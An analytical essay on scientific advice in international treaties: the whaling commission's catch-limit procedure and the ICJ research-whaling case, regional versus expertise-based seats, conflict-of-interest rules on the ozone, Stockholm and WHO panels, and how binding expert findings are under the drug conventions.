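In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, Hammond said, "The reasons were nothing to do with science, they were political." In the resignation letter, Hammond asked what the point was of having a scientific committee if its unanimous advice on such an important matter was "treated with contempt". Hammond also stressed that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Governments would still have had to settle how to inspect whaling ships and whether whales could be killed humanely.

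In a letter to The Independent, printed as *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to run the commission, and added that nobody outside the committee had yet established that its simulations were right. The first point is fair, because the committee's job was to advise. The second is weaker, because governments had commissioned the work and watched it for years, and their reason for rejecting it was not a flaw in the simulations.

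A year later the commission accepted the procedure but kept the catch limits at zero. The International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1999* (1999) explains that other work had to come first, including rules for inspectors and observers. There was a real need for such rules. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had hidden well over 100,000 catches from the commission, and no algorithm can keep a stock safe if whalers take several times the limit. But the talks on inspection, costs and other conditions went on for more than a decade and reached an impasse in 2006, by which time many of the governments involved didn't want them to succeed.

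Norway began using the algorithm on its own. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection, with a planned catch of 296 minke whales that year, 136 of them for research. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) confirms that Norway manages its minke hunt with the algorithm. Norway has since changed the settings itself, lowering the long-term target from 72% to 60% of the original stock, which allows larger catches. The Animal Welfare Institute, an American campaign group, accuses Norway of dropping the commission's scientific requirements and weakening its own monitoring.

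### Who politicized the science?

Pro-whaling governments blame the majority. In their view, the commission stopped serving a purpose stated in the convention's preamble, the "orderly development of the whaling industry", and then ignored its scientists when they found a safe way to resume whaling. *Role and Problems of the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission*, by Joji Morishita and Dan Goodman, also criticises the committee itself. It argues that the committee has come to mirror the split among governments and often fails to give agreed advice. Morishita was an official in Japan's Fisheries Agency, and Goodman worked for the institute that ran Japan's research hunts, so neither was neutral.

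Anti-whaling governments say earlier experience taught them to distrust whaling countries' science. In 1964, whaling countries overrode the best evidence the commission ever had, and they later used research permits to continue hunting under a scientific label. Each side has also accused the other of recruiting friendly countries to the commission for their votes. In 2006, the pro-whaling side won a vote by 33 to 32 on a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary", as *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaigners' press release on Scoop, reported. The declaration had no legal effect because changing the Schedule required a three-fourths majority.

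Academic accounts find fault with the commission in more than one period. Andresen (1993), in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, judged the commission partly by how closely its decisions matched scientific advice. The commission did badly on this measure until the mid-1960s, better until the late 1970s, and then worse again. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) credits better science with much of the early move towards conservation, and argues that the environmental movement later "hijacked" the commission.

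By the 1990s the scientific committee could calculate how many whales people could safely kill, but many of the commission's members had decided that people shouldn't kill whales for profit at all. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous communities for their own subsistence. A government can legitimately hold that position, but no survey could change it. It would have been more honest to argue for amending the convention than to keep asking the scientists for more studies.

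### Research whaling at the World Court

Japan had stopped commercial whaling in the late 1980s but continued to hunt in the Antarctic under research permits, and the meat went on sale. The commission could only ask Japan to reconsider. In *Resolution 1993-7* (1993), for instance, the International Whaling Commission took its Scientific Committee's comments into account and found that Japan's proposed research would not contribute information then needed to manage whaling. The resolution "invites" Japan to reconsider, but Japan continued hunting.

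In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, a programme under which Japan planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. On 31 March 2014 the judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the programme's permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", and ordered Japan to revoke them.

The judges accepted that the programme involved research in a broad sense, and asked whether its design and its use of killing were reasonable given its stated aims. They avoided deciding what good science is. The programme's record counted heavily against Japan. Its whalers had taken no humpbacks, and only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons. In 2012/13 they took 103 minke whales. Yet Japan had kept the same aims and catch targets, which made it hard to believe that the research needed that many whales. After killing about 3,600 minke whales,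 Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on the programme's data. It had also given little thought to non-lethal methods.

The court was able to stop whaling that the commission's scientists could only criticise. It checked whether Japan had behaved as if its scientific reasons were real, without taking sides on the biology. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, but it returned in late 2015 with a new research programme and a target of 333 minke whales a year.

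### Japan's exit and the 2026 meeting

In September 2018, at a meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed a way to resume commercial whaling of abundant stocks. The commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. It also adopted a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium and, as IISD reported, called lethal research unnecessary. Japan announced in December that it would leave, saying that the commission focused only on protecting whales and did not accommodate governments that wanted to use them sustainably. Japan's membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its commercial whalers set out the next day.

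Japan now hunts whales only in its own waters and has left the Antarctic, where neither the moratorium nor the court had stopped its whaling for long. It says it sets its quotas with the commission's algorithm. The procedure that the committee designed for the whole world is therefore used in Norway, which the moratorium doesn't bind, and in Japan, which has left the commission.

Some commission members are still trying to reopen the question. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, Antigua and Barbuda proposed lifting the moratorium but withdrew the proposal, according to The Tico Times' *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting* (2024). It tried again in Hobart, Australia, where the commission met from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo supported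 the new draft on "sustainable use". Grenada withdrew the draft on the last day.

The anti-whaling side didn't get what it wanted in Hobart either. Its plan for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which governments have argued over since the 1990s, again fell short of the required majority, Rhein-Zeitung's *Walschutzgebiet im Südatlantik scheitert erneut an Blockade* (2026) reported. Creating a sanctuary changes the Schedule, so it needs the same three-fourths majority as a new quota. The commission still sets catch limits above zero only for indigenous subsistence hunts, and in 2024 it extended those limits for six years from 2026 under a new procedure, according to NOAA's *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting*.

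## Should treaty experts be chosen by region or by expertise?

The whaling commission lets each government send as many scientists as it likes. Other expert bodies have a limited number of seats, so someone has to decide whether to fill them by region, expertise or both. The Stockholm Convention gives each UN region a fixed number of seats on its review committee. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel looks for experts with skills it lacks and aims to draw about half of its members from developing countries.

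Fixed seats guarantee representation for regions that might otherwise have few experts on the body. But they depend on the governments of each region agreeing on names, and in 2025 the governments of one region couldn't agree. A broad target combined with a published list of missing skills seems to work better, provided that someone pays for the experts to travel.

### Who nominates and who chooses

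| Expert body | Who puts names forward | Who chooses | Rule on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm review committee | Governments, through their UN regional group | Conference of the parties | Fixed number of seats for each region |
| Ozone technology panel | Individual governments | Meeting of the Parties | About half from developing countries |
| The technology panel's five committees | Individual governments, sometimes at a co-chair's suggestion | The committee's co-chairs, after consulting the panel | About half from developing countries |
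| WHO emergency committees | Governments (one roster place each) and the Director-General | Director-General | Expertise and geography, without quotas |
| Whaling commission's Scientific Committee | Governments | Governments | None |

The Ozone Secretariat's published terms of reference require the technology panel and its committees to issue a table, at least once a year, of the expertise they have and lack. Governments can then nominate people with the missing expertise. A co-chair who knows a suitable person can suggest the name to that person's government. The committee co-chairs appoint members themselves, for up to four years at a time, so they can fill a gap without waiting for a conference.

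Governments still have some control over who joins the panel. The co-chairs can't propose anyone for the panel itself without the agreement of that person's government, so a government can keep out one of its own scientists whom it finds awkward.

Five regional groups choose their nominees for the Stockholm committee separately, which makes it harder to ensure that its 31 members together cover toxicology, farming and industrial chemistry. WHO's Director-General can assemble a committee with the expertise an outbreak requires within days. This is useful in an emergency, but the members owe their places to the official they advise.

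### Developing countries on the ozone panels

The Ozone Secretariat counted the panels' members in July 2026. The table shows how many came from "Article 5" countries, the developing countries to which Article 5 of the Protocol gives more time to comply:

| Panel | Members from Article 5 countries | Share | Co-chairs from Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and economics | 9 of 19 | 47% | 1 of 3 |
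| Environmental effects | 6 of 32 | 19% | 0 of 2 |
| Science (people at its review meeting) | 6 of 66 | 9% | 1 of 4 |

Only the technology panel has terms of reference, so the goal of about 50% Article 5 members applies only to the panel and its committees. Exactly half the members of the methyl bromide and fire suppression committees were Article 5 members. In the other three committees, the share was between 39% and 42%.

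The target probably helped, but the panels also cover different subjects. Engineers in most developing countries install and repair air conditioners, but far fewer countries have research groups that study the stratosphere. Limited funding may also have kept the scientific panel's figure low. The treaty's trust fund paid for only six Article 5 experts to attend the review meeting, and six came. It had paid for two to attend the panel's 2022 meeting.

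Article 5 status is also a rough guide to who needs help. Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are not Article 5 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of background information on membership* (2026). So a Tajik engineer on the technology panel would count towards the half of its members from developed countries and would not normally qualify for travel money from the fund.

### Travel money and the English-only rule

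In 2025 the trust fund paid for 78 trips by Article 5 experts to meetings of the panels and their committees, at an average of about $4,000 each. EU projects pay for a few experts from richer countries. The rest depend on their employers or governments. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in July 2026 the technology panel told the parties its experts had trouble getting governments to pay. Barbados asked how many experts from richer countries needed help, but the panel had no estimate.

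A seat on a committee doesn't guarantee that its holder can attend meetings. The medical and chemicals committee had 14 Article 5 members in 2026, but only four Article 5 experts are recorded at its Paris meeting in April 2024 and ten at its London meeting a year later. The membership may have changed in between, and some members may have taken part in other ways. The methyl bromide committee, with seven Article 5 members in 2026, had between six and nine Article 5 experts at each of its meetings from 2023 to 2025.

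The technology panel and its committees meet and write only in English. This saves money and time for a body of volunteers, but it rules out experts who can't argue a technical point in English. To save money, the parties also agreed in November 2026 that the bureau, the small group of officers who run their annual meeting, would meet only in English and that software would help translate meeting documents, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

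Language seems to affect who takes part in international science. In 2011 Claudia Ho-Lem, Hisham Zerriffi and Milind Kandlikar published a count, by country, of the people who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. They found that about 45% of countries had never supplied an author, and that more than three-quarters of the authors came from Europe and North America. Countries supplied more authors if they were rich, populous or English-speaking, or had more people with higher education. The panel does try to balance its author teams by region, so such efforts may not achieve much without fixed seats or a numerical target.

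### Two empty Eastern European seats

According to a Stockholm Convention decision, the parties had appointed 17 experts to the convention's review committee for terms ending on 4 May 2026. In May 2025 they elected only 15 for the next terms. Both unfilled seats belong to Eastern Europe, which has three of the committee's 31 seats.

Eastern European governments did have candidates. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the dispute over their nominations came up on 9 May, the last day of the joint conferences in Geneva, first under the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste. The Eastern European group reported that two governments had blocked its nominations and that it had then settled them by a vote. Russia objected that the group had never agreed to vote. The conference's president, Anita Sowińska, ruled that no nominations had been received.

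Czechia and Ukraine challenged the ruling, so the whole conference should have voted on it. Russia asked for a secret ballot and for a check on whether enough parties were still present. After a long delay, too few were found to be present, and the ruling stood. The Stockholm and Rotterdam conferences also lacked a quorum, so they couldn't accept the Eastern European names either. In the Rotterdam Convention's list of new members for its chemical committee, the entry for Eastern Europe reads "No decision taken".

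The Stockholm committee can work with 29 members. The Eastern European governments, including those that had supported the nominations, lost most from the dispute because from May 2026 their region had at most one expert on the committee.

Six months later, a similar dispute arose under the ozone treaty over a seat on its compliance committee, whose members are governments rather than independent experts. The dispute kept the closing session in Nairobi going late into the night, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The parties also elected nobody from Eastern Europe to their bureau, for the first time since they agreed in 1990 to rotate its top posts among the regions.

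One cause was a disagreement over who belongs to the Eastern European group. The UN's list of 23 Eastern European states doesn't include the five Central Asian ones, but between 2005 and 2015 the group put forward Central Asian officials for ozone posts four times. Kazakhstan and its neighbours say these nominations show they belong. In July 2026 Czechia and five other EU members offered to let Central Asians stand for some posts if all 23 listed members agreed, but the Central Asian governments refused the offer.

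No outside body can settle the argument. The groups are informal and meet in private, and the UN's lawyers have pointed out that no UN decision defines a regional group or sets rules for who may join one. That July, the group agreed on Azerbaijan for the compliance seat, and Uzbekistan, which had offered its own candidate, stood aside. This solved the immediate problem but left the question of membership open.

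The technology panel is less exposed to this kind of deadlock because individual governments nominate its members. Governments can also draw the regions differently. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, uses its own six regions, and several UN climate bodies reserve places for small island states and the least developed countries. Developing countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia had never had a seat on the board of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, so in 2004 the parties created a rotating seat that a country from the region could hold. One has held it every fourth year since 2005.

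### Do regional seats bring local knowledge and trust?

People who favour regional seats argue that experts from a region know its conditions. In July 2026 Bahrain asked the ozone treaty's refrigeration committee how one type of air conditioning performs in very hot countries, and the committee had no evidence. Saudi Arabia argued the same week that any change to the panel's membership should protect the representation of hot countries. With more members from the Gulf, the committee might have known the answer or made sure someone looked for it.

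A regionally balanced committee can still lack data for places where nobody has taken measurements. Half of the fire suppression committee's members come from developing countries, but delegates asked it why a map in its report covered only Europe. The committee replied that the map was an example based on the available data. In that case, more monitoring stations would have done more to fill the gap than more seats for developing countries.

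Choosing experts by region may also make governments trust a finding more, and comply more willingly, because someone from their part of the world helped to write it. The two chemicals treaties, the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions, suggest that this effect is limited. Both fill their expert committees by region, yet governments accept the Stockholm committee's recommendations far more often than the Rotterdam committee's. The difference must come mostly from something else, such as the Rotterdam Convention's veto.

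Regional seats may matter more for whether governments accept the body. Senegal asked in July for more African experts on the technology panel, and for mentoring to prepare them. If the panel ignored such requests for years, African governments would have a fair reason to doubt that it was examining the questions that matter to them, even if they found no fault with its answers.

### Thin expertise and loyalty to capitals

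The simplest objection to regional seats is that some regions have few specialists in a narrow field. Even the technology panel, which can recruit anywhere, finds it increasingly hard to balance its membership by region and gender, because it relies on volunteers. Many of its experts have served for well over a decade, and the panel expects some to leave after the 2026 assessment. Reserving seats for particular regions narrows the search further. A panel on the most advanced AI models would soon have this problem, since companies in only a few countries train them.

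Critics also worry that members chosen by governments will speak for those governments. Some members rely on their ministries for information, as the Sierra Leonean member did on chlorpyrifos. This may be harmless, since ministries often hold the local data that a regional member is supposed to bring, but it is harder to defend if the ministry also decides what the member concludes.

Some statistical evidence supports this worry, though it comes from bodies that do other work. In 2005 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo examined how judges at the International Court of Justice voted. The judges are supposed to be independent, and by custom the seats are spread among the world's regions. Judges sided with their own country about 90% of the time when it was a party to the case. They also tended to favour countries about as rich as their own. But Posner and de Figueiredo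 found little or no evidence that regional ties affected the votes.

If treaty experts behave in the same way, a member in a regional seat is more likely to defend one country than to represent the region. The other countries in the region would then gain less from the seat than the rule seems meant to give them.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a board that approved projects for earning carbon credits. Its ten members served in a personal capacity, and five of the seats went to the five UN regions. In 2010 Florens Flues, Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa analysed the board's decisions on about 250 proposed methods and 1,000 projects. They found that political and economic interests, as well as the formal quality of the proposals, helped explain what the board approved.

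Both bodies decided who won a case or could earn money, so their members had more reason to favour their own country than a chemist has when estimating how long a pesticide lasts in soil. They are more comparable to committees that advise on exemptions, because that advice can determine whether a use that matters to one country's farmers continues.

These findings support keeping serving officials off expert panels, as the technology panel's rules do, more than they support dropping regional balance. Treaty rules can also provide for deadlock within a region. If a regional group has not agreed on names by a set date, any government in it could nominate someone directly, and the conference could choose among the candidates early in its meeting. In May 2025 the Eastern European group had names to offer, and under such a rule the conference could have voted on them before so many delegates left.

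## Can industry experts sit on treaty panels without biasing them?

The people who know best whether a substitute for a harmful chemical works often have jobs at the companies that sell it. A panel that excludes them may get the engineering wrong, and a panel that includes them may end up favouring their employers. (The UN's scientific panel on AI, some of whose members work for technology companies, faces the same problem.)

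The ozone treaty's technology panel includes industry experts and relies on them to disclose their interests. This has probably worked better than excluding them would have. The main weakness is that outsiders can read the disclosures but can't easily find out what the panel did about them.

### The ozone panel's rules

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19*, a panel member had a conflict of interest only if an interest "would influence the expert's work". That was hard to establish, because someone had to predict how the member would behave. In 2012 the parties replaced this test because they wanted to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. They cited the procedures of the UN's climate panel and the Stockholm committee as precedents.

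A conflict of interest is now any current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependants, that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the member's objectivity, gives someone an unfair advantage, or appears to do either. This "reasonable person" test does not require proof that the member is biased.

Members must disclose their interests every year and report any significant change within 30 days. These interests include patents, shares, jobs (paid or unpaid), research funding and important advice to governments. Members must also disclose who pays for their work on the panel.

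Panel members can withhold information for certain reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. But they must declare that they are doing so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

Past interests don't count once they have ended and can no longer reasonably affect the work. Possible future interests don't count either, though a pending job application does. Strong opinions are also allowed. An expert who has argued for years against a refrigerant can still help assess it, and the panel is supposed to balance such views by choosing members who disagree. This seems right because a rule against strong opinions would exclude many of the people who have studied a question longest.

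If a possible conflict of interest comes up, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle it. They can consult a small advisory body of government officials and, if necessary, ask for an outside mediator. If that fails, a committee's co-chairs can recuse an ordinary member, who can appeal to the technology panel. Recusing a member of the panel requires the votes of three-fourths of the other members. With 19 members, that means 14 of 18 votes, so five members can block a recusal.

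A panel can recuse a member from a decision but still let them join the discussion. Even a fully recused member can answer questions if the other members ask.

### A co-chair from a chemical company

Takeshi Eriguchi is one of the three co-chairs of the medical and chemicals committee. In a declaration signed in January 2026 and published in the Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*, Eriguchi reports working as a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs, HFCs and newer fluorinated chemicals. AGC pays for Eriguchi's participation. Eriguchi reports owning no shares in companies with an interest in the committee's work.

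The rules allow industry experts to serve. Members must disclose a job at a chemical company, but whether it amounts to a conflict of interest depends on the question before the committee. When the committee assessed a Canadian technology for destroying old refrigerants in 2026, a reasonable person would probably not have worried about Eriguchi's job at AGC, unless the company had a stake in a rival technology. A question about emissions from HCFC factories would be different, because AGC makes HCFCs. In that case, it would be sensible for Eriguchi to explain how such factories work and leave the conclusions to others.

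As a committee co-chair, Eriguchi also sits on the technology panel, so only a three-fourths vote of that panel could force a recusal. An ordinary committee member with the same job would be easier to recuse. Co-chairs should be easier to recuse than ordinary members, because they have more influence over a report.

Eriguchi's position isn't unusual. At least 15 of the committee's roughly 36 members declare jobs, posts or consulting work with companies or trade groups that have a stake in its subjects. They include employees of the chemical makers Chemours, Solstice and Orbia and of the inhaler makers AstraZeneca, GSK and Chiesi. Others are academics, doctors who treat asthma, and government advisers.

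The published declarations are informative but not always consistent or current. A third co-chair, Jianjun Zhang, reports an unpaid post at a Chinese trade association for the fluorine industry, but answers "None" in the part of the form that asks about positions. Two other members' declarations had expired at the end of 2025, although most of their colleagues had signed new ones by February 2026. These look like clerical slips rather than attempts to hide anything, but they suggest that nobody checks the forms very closely.

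A more serious gap is that the 2012 rules don't require the panel to publish recusals. Under the earlier rules, its annual reports had to describe any conflicts that had come up and how members had resolved them. The 2012 rules dropped that requirement and keep the advisory body's advice confidential, so the public can learn where Eriguchi works but not whether the committee has ever asked Eriguchi to step aside.

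Company hospitality raises a related problem. Two manufacturers, Danfoss and Midea, hosted the refrigeration committee's meetings in 2025, and a European association of foam-ingredient producers hosted the foams committee in Brussels in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat explains that the committees look for cheap venues, which can include a member's office. The code of conduct tells members not to accept "significant gifts, hospitality or other benefits" from organisations likely to have dealings with the panel. A free meeting room is arguably not a personal benefit, so it may not break the code.

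Meeting at a company also doesn't save much. The venue, catering and any field trip for the refrigeration committee's meetings cost about $7,600 in Luxor in 2022 and about $5,300 in Paris in 2023. Spending under the treaty runs to millions of dollars a year, so that seems a small price to avoid meeting at a company whose products the committee assesses.

### How the Stockholm rules differ

The Stockholm Convention's review committee has had its own rules since 2005, set out in the Stockholm Convention's *SC-1/8*. They look further back than the ozone rules, but they are less open and put more trust in governments:

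| | Ozone technology panel | Stockholm review committee |
|---|---|---|
| Past interests | Don't count | Jobs, paid work and funding from the past four years count |
| Whose interests count | The member's, partner's and dependants' | The member's, partner's and those of the unit the member works for |
| Ties to governments | Members must disclose important advice to governments | The form asks mainly about companies and trade groups |
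| Who can read the declarations | Anyone | The secretariat and, where appropriate, the parties and their officers |
| Who can exclude a member | The committee's co-chairs, or three-fourths of the panel | The conference of the parties |
| Observers at meetings | No | Yes |

The Stockholm committee's four-year rule would cover cases that the ozone rules miss. John Owens, a consultant on the medical and chemicals committee, used to work for 3M, which made substitutes for ozone-depleting substances until 2025. Owens mentions the job, but former jobs normally don't matter under the ozone rules. On the Stockholm committee, Owens would have to declare any such job held within the past four years.

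Excluding someone from the Stockholm committee is slow, though. Governments are mainly responsible for checking the experts they nominate. If the secretariat sees a conflict later, the conference's officers can recommend a suspension, but the conference decides at its next session. The conference meets every two years, so a member with a conflict could take part in two stages of a chemical's review before it decides. A decision reproduced on InforMEA recommended a quicker procedure, with a closed session on conflicts before each committee meeting. The chair would then consult the conference's president and the convention's executive secretary about whether the member should take part.

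The Stockholm rules also miss the interests behind some of the committee's disputes. When members argued over exemptions for chlorpyrifos, many were defending uses that mattered to their own countries' farmers, and they could do that without any tie to a pesticide company. The ozone rules handle government interests a little better. Bella Maranion, a co-chair of the technology panel, works full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In a 2025 declaration in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, Maranion describes the agency's interest in the treaty and denies helping to develop significant US positions for treaty meetings.

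The Convention on Biological Diversity has a reasonable way to report what happens after experts disclose their interests. In November 2024 the parties to its Nagoya Protocol, which covers genetic resources, strengthened their procedure for expert groups. Under the convention's *Procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest in expert groups* (2024), experts now promise on the disclosure form to recuse themselves from relevant work if they turn out to have a conflict. The parties also asked the secretariat to tell each group about its members' significant interests at the start of a meeting, and to publish a summary of all declarations and any action taken. The ozone panel could do the same without naming everyone who had a minor conflict.

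### A new chemicals panel without a policy

Governments have found it much harder to agree on rules for the newest UN science panel, which covers chemicals, waste and pollution. The panel can't impose obligations, but its assessments of the evidence could affect which chemicals governments restrict.

When the UN Environment Assembly called for the panel in 2022, it wanted a body that could both address conflicts of interest and safeguard commercially sensitive information (Geneva Environment Network, *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest*, 2023). These aims are hard to combine because companies have much of the data on their own chemicals, and the more of it they keep confidential, the less outsiders can check how the panel interprets it.

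The UN secretariat produced a first draft of a conflict-of-interest policy in November 2023. Scientists and campaigners wanted strict rules. *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (2023), by Andreas Schäffer and colleagues, recommended regular audits of the panel's work and warned against confusing financial or political conflicts with legitimate interests and biases. IPEN (2025) wanted the panel to publish all disclosures and its evaluations of them online.

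At talks in Geneva in June 2024, governments disagreed about whether the panel's conflict-of-interest policy should refer to WHO's procedures, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 June 2024* (2024). They also removed a reference to potential conflicts of interest from the panel's general principles. A year later in Punta del Este, Uruguay, they founded the panel but referred the draft policy to its first session. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) describes a related argument over whether outside observers could attend meetings of the panel's expert committee. Some governments worried that observers would politicize the science, but one delegate replied that the Stockholm committee already admits them.

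That first session, in February 2026, did not reach the policy. Governments agreed on only 12 of the 50 rules of procedure and couldn't adopt an agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). One obstacle was another dispute over Eastern European seats, which Russia didn't want to settle by a vote. According to the bulletin, it was unclear how much of the deadlock was due to geopolitics, economic interests or a wish to weaken research on pollution.

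Ninety members sent representatives to an informal meeting on the rules in Bangkok in October, and the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* is due on 14 December 2026. The first session has yet to resume, so the panel still has no conflict-of-interest policy more than three years after the first draft. The panel may still be able to work without one, since the UN's climate panel did so for over 20 years before adopting a policy in 2011. But strict rules will be more awkward to introduce once experts have taken their seats.

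### WHO's influenza advisers in 2009

WHO had conflict-of-interest rules in 2009 but did not publish the results of applying them. It named only the chair of the emergency committee on the new influenza virus, saying it wanted to protect the other members from outside pressure. In June 2009, after consulting the committee, Director-General Margaret Chan declared a pandemic. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed in advance. The virus turned out to be milder than many had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

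In June 2010 the journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published an investigation in the BMJ, a British medical journal. They reported that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidelines on pandemic drugs and vaccines had received money from Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which sold influenza drugs. The experts had disclosed these ties elsewhere, but WHO had not published them with the guidelines. The same month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, criticised WHO's secrecy and accused the agency of causing unjustified fear.

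WHO released the committee members' names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts, including work for vaccine makers. WHO had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone.

In May 2011, a review committee led by the American health policy expert Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. But it criticised WHO for keeping the members' names secret and for lacking a robust, open system for managing conflicts of interest.

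The review's main finding is plausible, even though WHO itself convened the review and interviews and documents may not reveal quiet influence. WHO's definition of a pandemic at the time depended on how widely a virus was spreading, not on how severe it was, and by June 2009 the virus was clearly spreading in several regions. Experts with no industry ties would very likely have given the same advice. The 2004 guidelines are harder to defend, because some of the experts who wrote them had received payments from companies whose products they were evaluating.

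WHO now publishes the names of an emergency committee's members and asks them about conflicts of interest before they give advice. If it had done this in 2009, it would still have had to defend its choice of experts, but not its decision to keep their names secret.

### Should panels exclude industry experts?

There is good evidence that financial ties can affect experts' judgement. In 2014 the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a study of 15 years of votes on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. Members with ties only to the company whose product was under review had about a 63% chance of voting in its favour, compared with 52% for members with no ties. But members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such bias.

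That last result at least partly supports the ozone panel's approach. Its medical and chemicals committee includes people from rival companies, who have reasons to challenge exaggerated claims about one another's products. Competition is less useful when the companies share an interest, as makers of fluorinated chemicals do in how strictly governments treat PFAS.

The ozone treaty's history also counts in favour of including industry. Reviewers from companies that made or used CFCs helped make the case for the phase-out agreed in London in 1990. In a 2003 history of the treaty, the policy scholar Edward Parson credited much of the treaty's success to the technology panel, because it brought together engineers who could solve one another's problems. But CFC makers had substitutes to sell, and industry experts might have been much less helpful if their companies had stood only to lose from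 the treaty. Companies were closer to that position in the disputes over methyl bromide exemptions, which were much more bitter.

Tobacco is the strongest case for excluding industry experts. In 2000 an inquiry for WHO found that tobacco companies had secretly used supposedly independent experts to undermine WHO's work. The parties to WHO's tobacco treaty have since agreed to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. They lose little expertise by excluding the industry, since scientists can judge whether smoking causes cancer without its help.

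For most chemicals, unlike tobacco, a committee without industry members still needs to know where companies use the chemical and whether the alternatives work, and it often has to ask the companies. The Stockholm committee asked them about UV-328, and the aviation industry's assurances turned out to be wrong. It's unclear whether an aircraft engineer on the committee would have caught the mistake or repeated it.

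A reasonable compromise is to let industry experts explain the technology and criticise drafts, but not lead the work or decide the conclusions when their employer's products are at stake. The ozone treaty's rules already allow this. The treaty's panel would be easier to trust if it had to publish each recusal and if a simple majority, rather than three-fourths, could remove a co-chair from a topic.

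## Can an expert finding change treaty obligations automatically?

An expert finding can change treaty obligations automatically only in narrow cases. Under the UN's main drug treaty, if a government fails to submit an estimate of the morphine it needs for a year, an expert board can set the amount the country may obtain, without a vote by other governments. Some fisheries commissions calculate catch limits with a formula, but governments still adopt the result. In nearly every other case, an expert finding changes obligations only if governments act on it.

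### Six degrees of effect

Expert findings differ in how strongly they bind governments. A good way to compare them is to ask what happens if governments do nothing:

| Effect of the finding | If governments do nothing | Where the bodies described so far stand |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing changes | The whaling commission's scientists, in practice; the Rotterdam Convention's chemicals committee |
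| Governments or officials must consider it | Nothing changes | The ozone panels; the Stockholm review committee; WHO's emergency committees |
| Governments must give reasons for departing from it | Nothing changes | None, though countries that restrict travel more than WHO recommends must explain why |
| It takes effect unless governments vote it down | The finding stands | The Stockholm committee, but only when it rejects a nomination |
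| It takes effect temporarily until governments confirm it | The finding lapses | None, though a draft AI treaty contains a 30-day power of this general kind |
| It feeds a formula that governments agreed in advance | The formula sets the new number | The whaling commission's formula of the 1970s, on paper |

Practice can differ from the rules, as it did with the whaling quotas of the 1960s. A change can also become binding quickly without being automatic. Governments must still adopt ozone adjustments, for example, before they take effect.

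Requiring treaty parties to give reasons when they depart from expert advice would be a simple way to strengthen the bodies in the first two rows. When the Stockholm conference raised the number of exemptions for chlorpyrifos from seven to 22, no rule required it to explain why it added exemptions the committee had left out.

### WHO and the drug conventions

The UN drug treaties give experts more formal weight, at least on scientific questions. The 1961 convention covers narcotic drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 convention covers psychotropic substances such as LSD and amphetamines. Both sort drugs into schedules with different levels of control. WHO assesses a drug, with advice from its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, and recommends a schedule. The 53 governments on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs then decide.

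Under Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), WHO's assessments "shall be determinative as to medical and scientific matters". If WHO finds that a drug causes dependence, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs has to accept that finding. But the Commission also weighs economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and it "may" schedule the drug, by a two-thirds majority of its members, or decline to. It can also choose a different schedule from the one WHO recommended, according to *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration.

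Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), WHO's scientific findings can't change the drug schedules by themselves. It allows the Commission to change the schedules "in accordance with the recommendation" of WHO. On a plain reading, the Commission can accept or refuse a recommendation but can't adopt a change that WHO hasn't recommended, which gives WHO something close to a veto over changes.

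Once the Commission has voted, other governments can do little to avoid its decision. A decision under the 1961 convention binds each party on the day it receives the notice. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but it stays in force in the meantime. Under the 1971 convention, a decision takes effect after 180 days. A party that can't apply all the controls on a newly added drug must state its reasons and still apply a minimum set, such as licences for manufacture and trade. But under the Stockholm Convention, a party can opt out of a whole listing.

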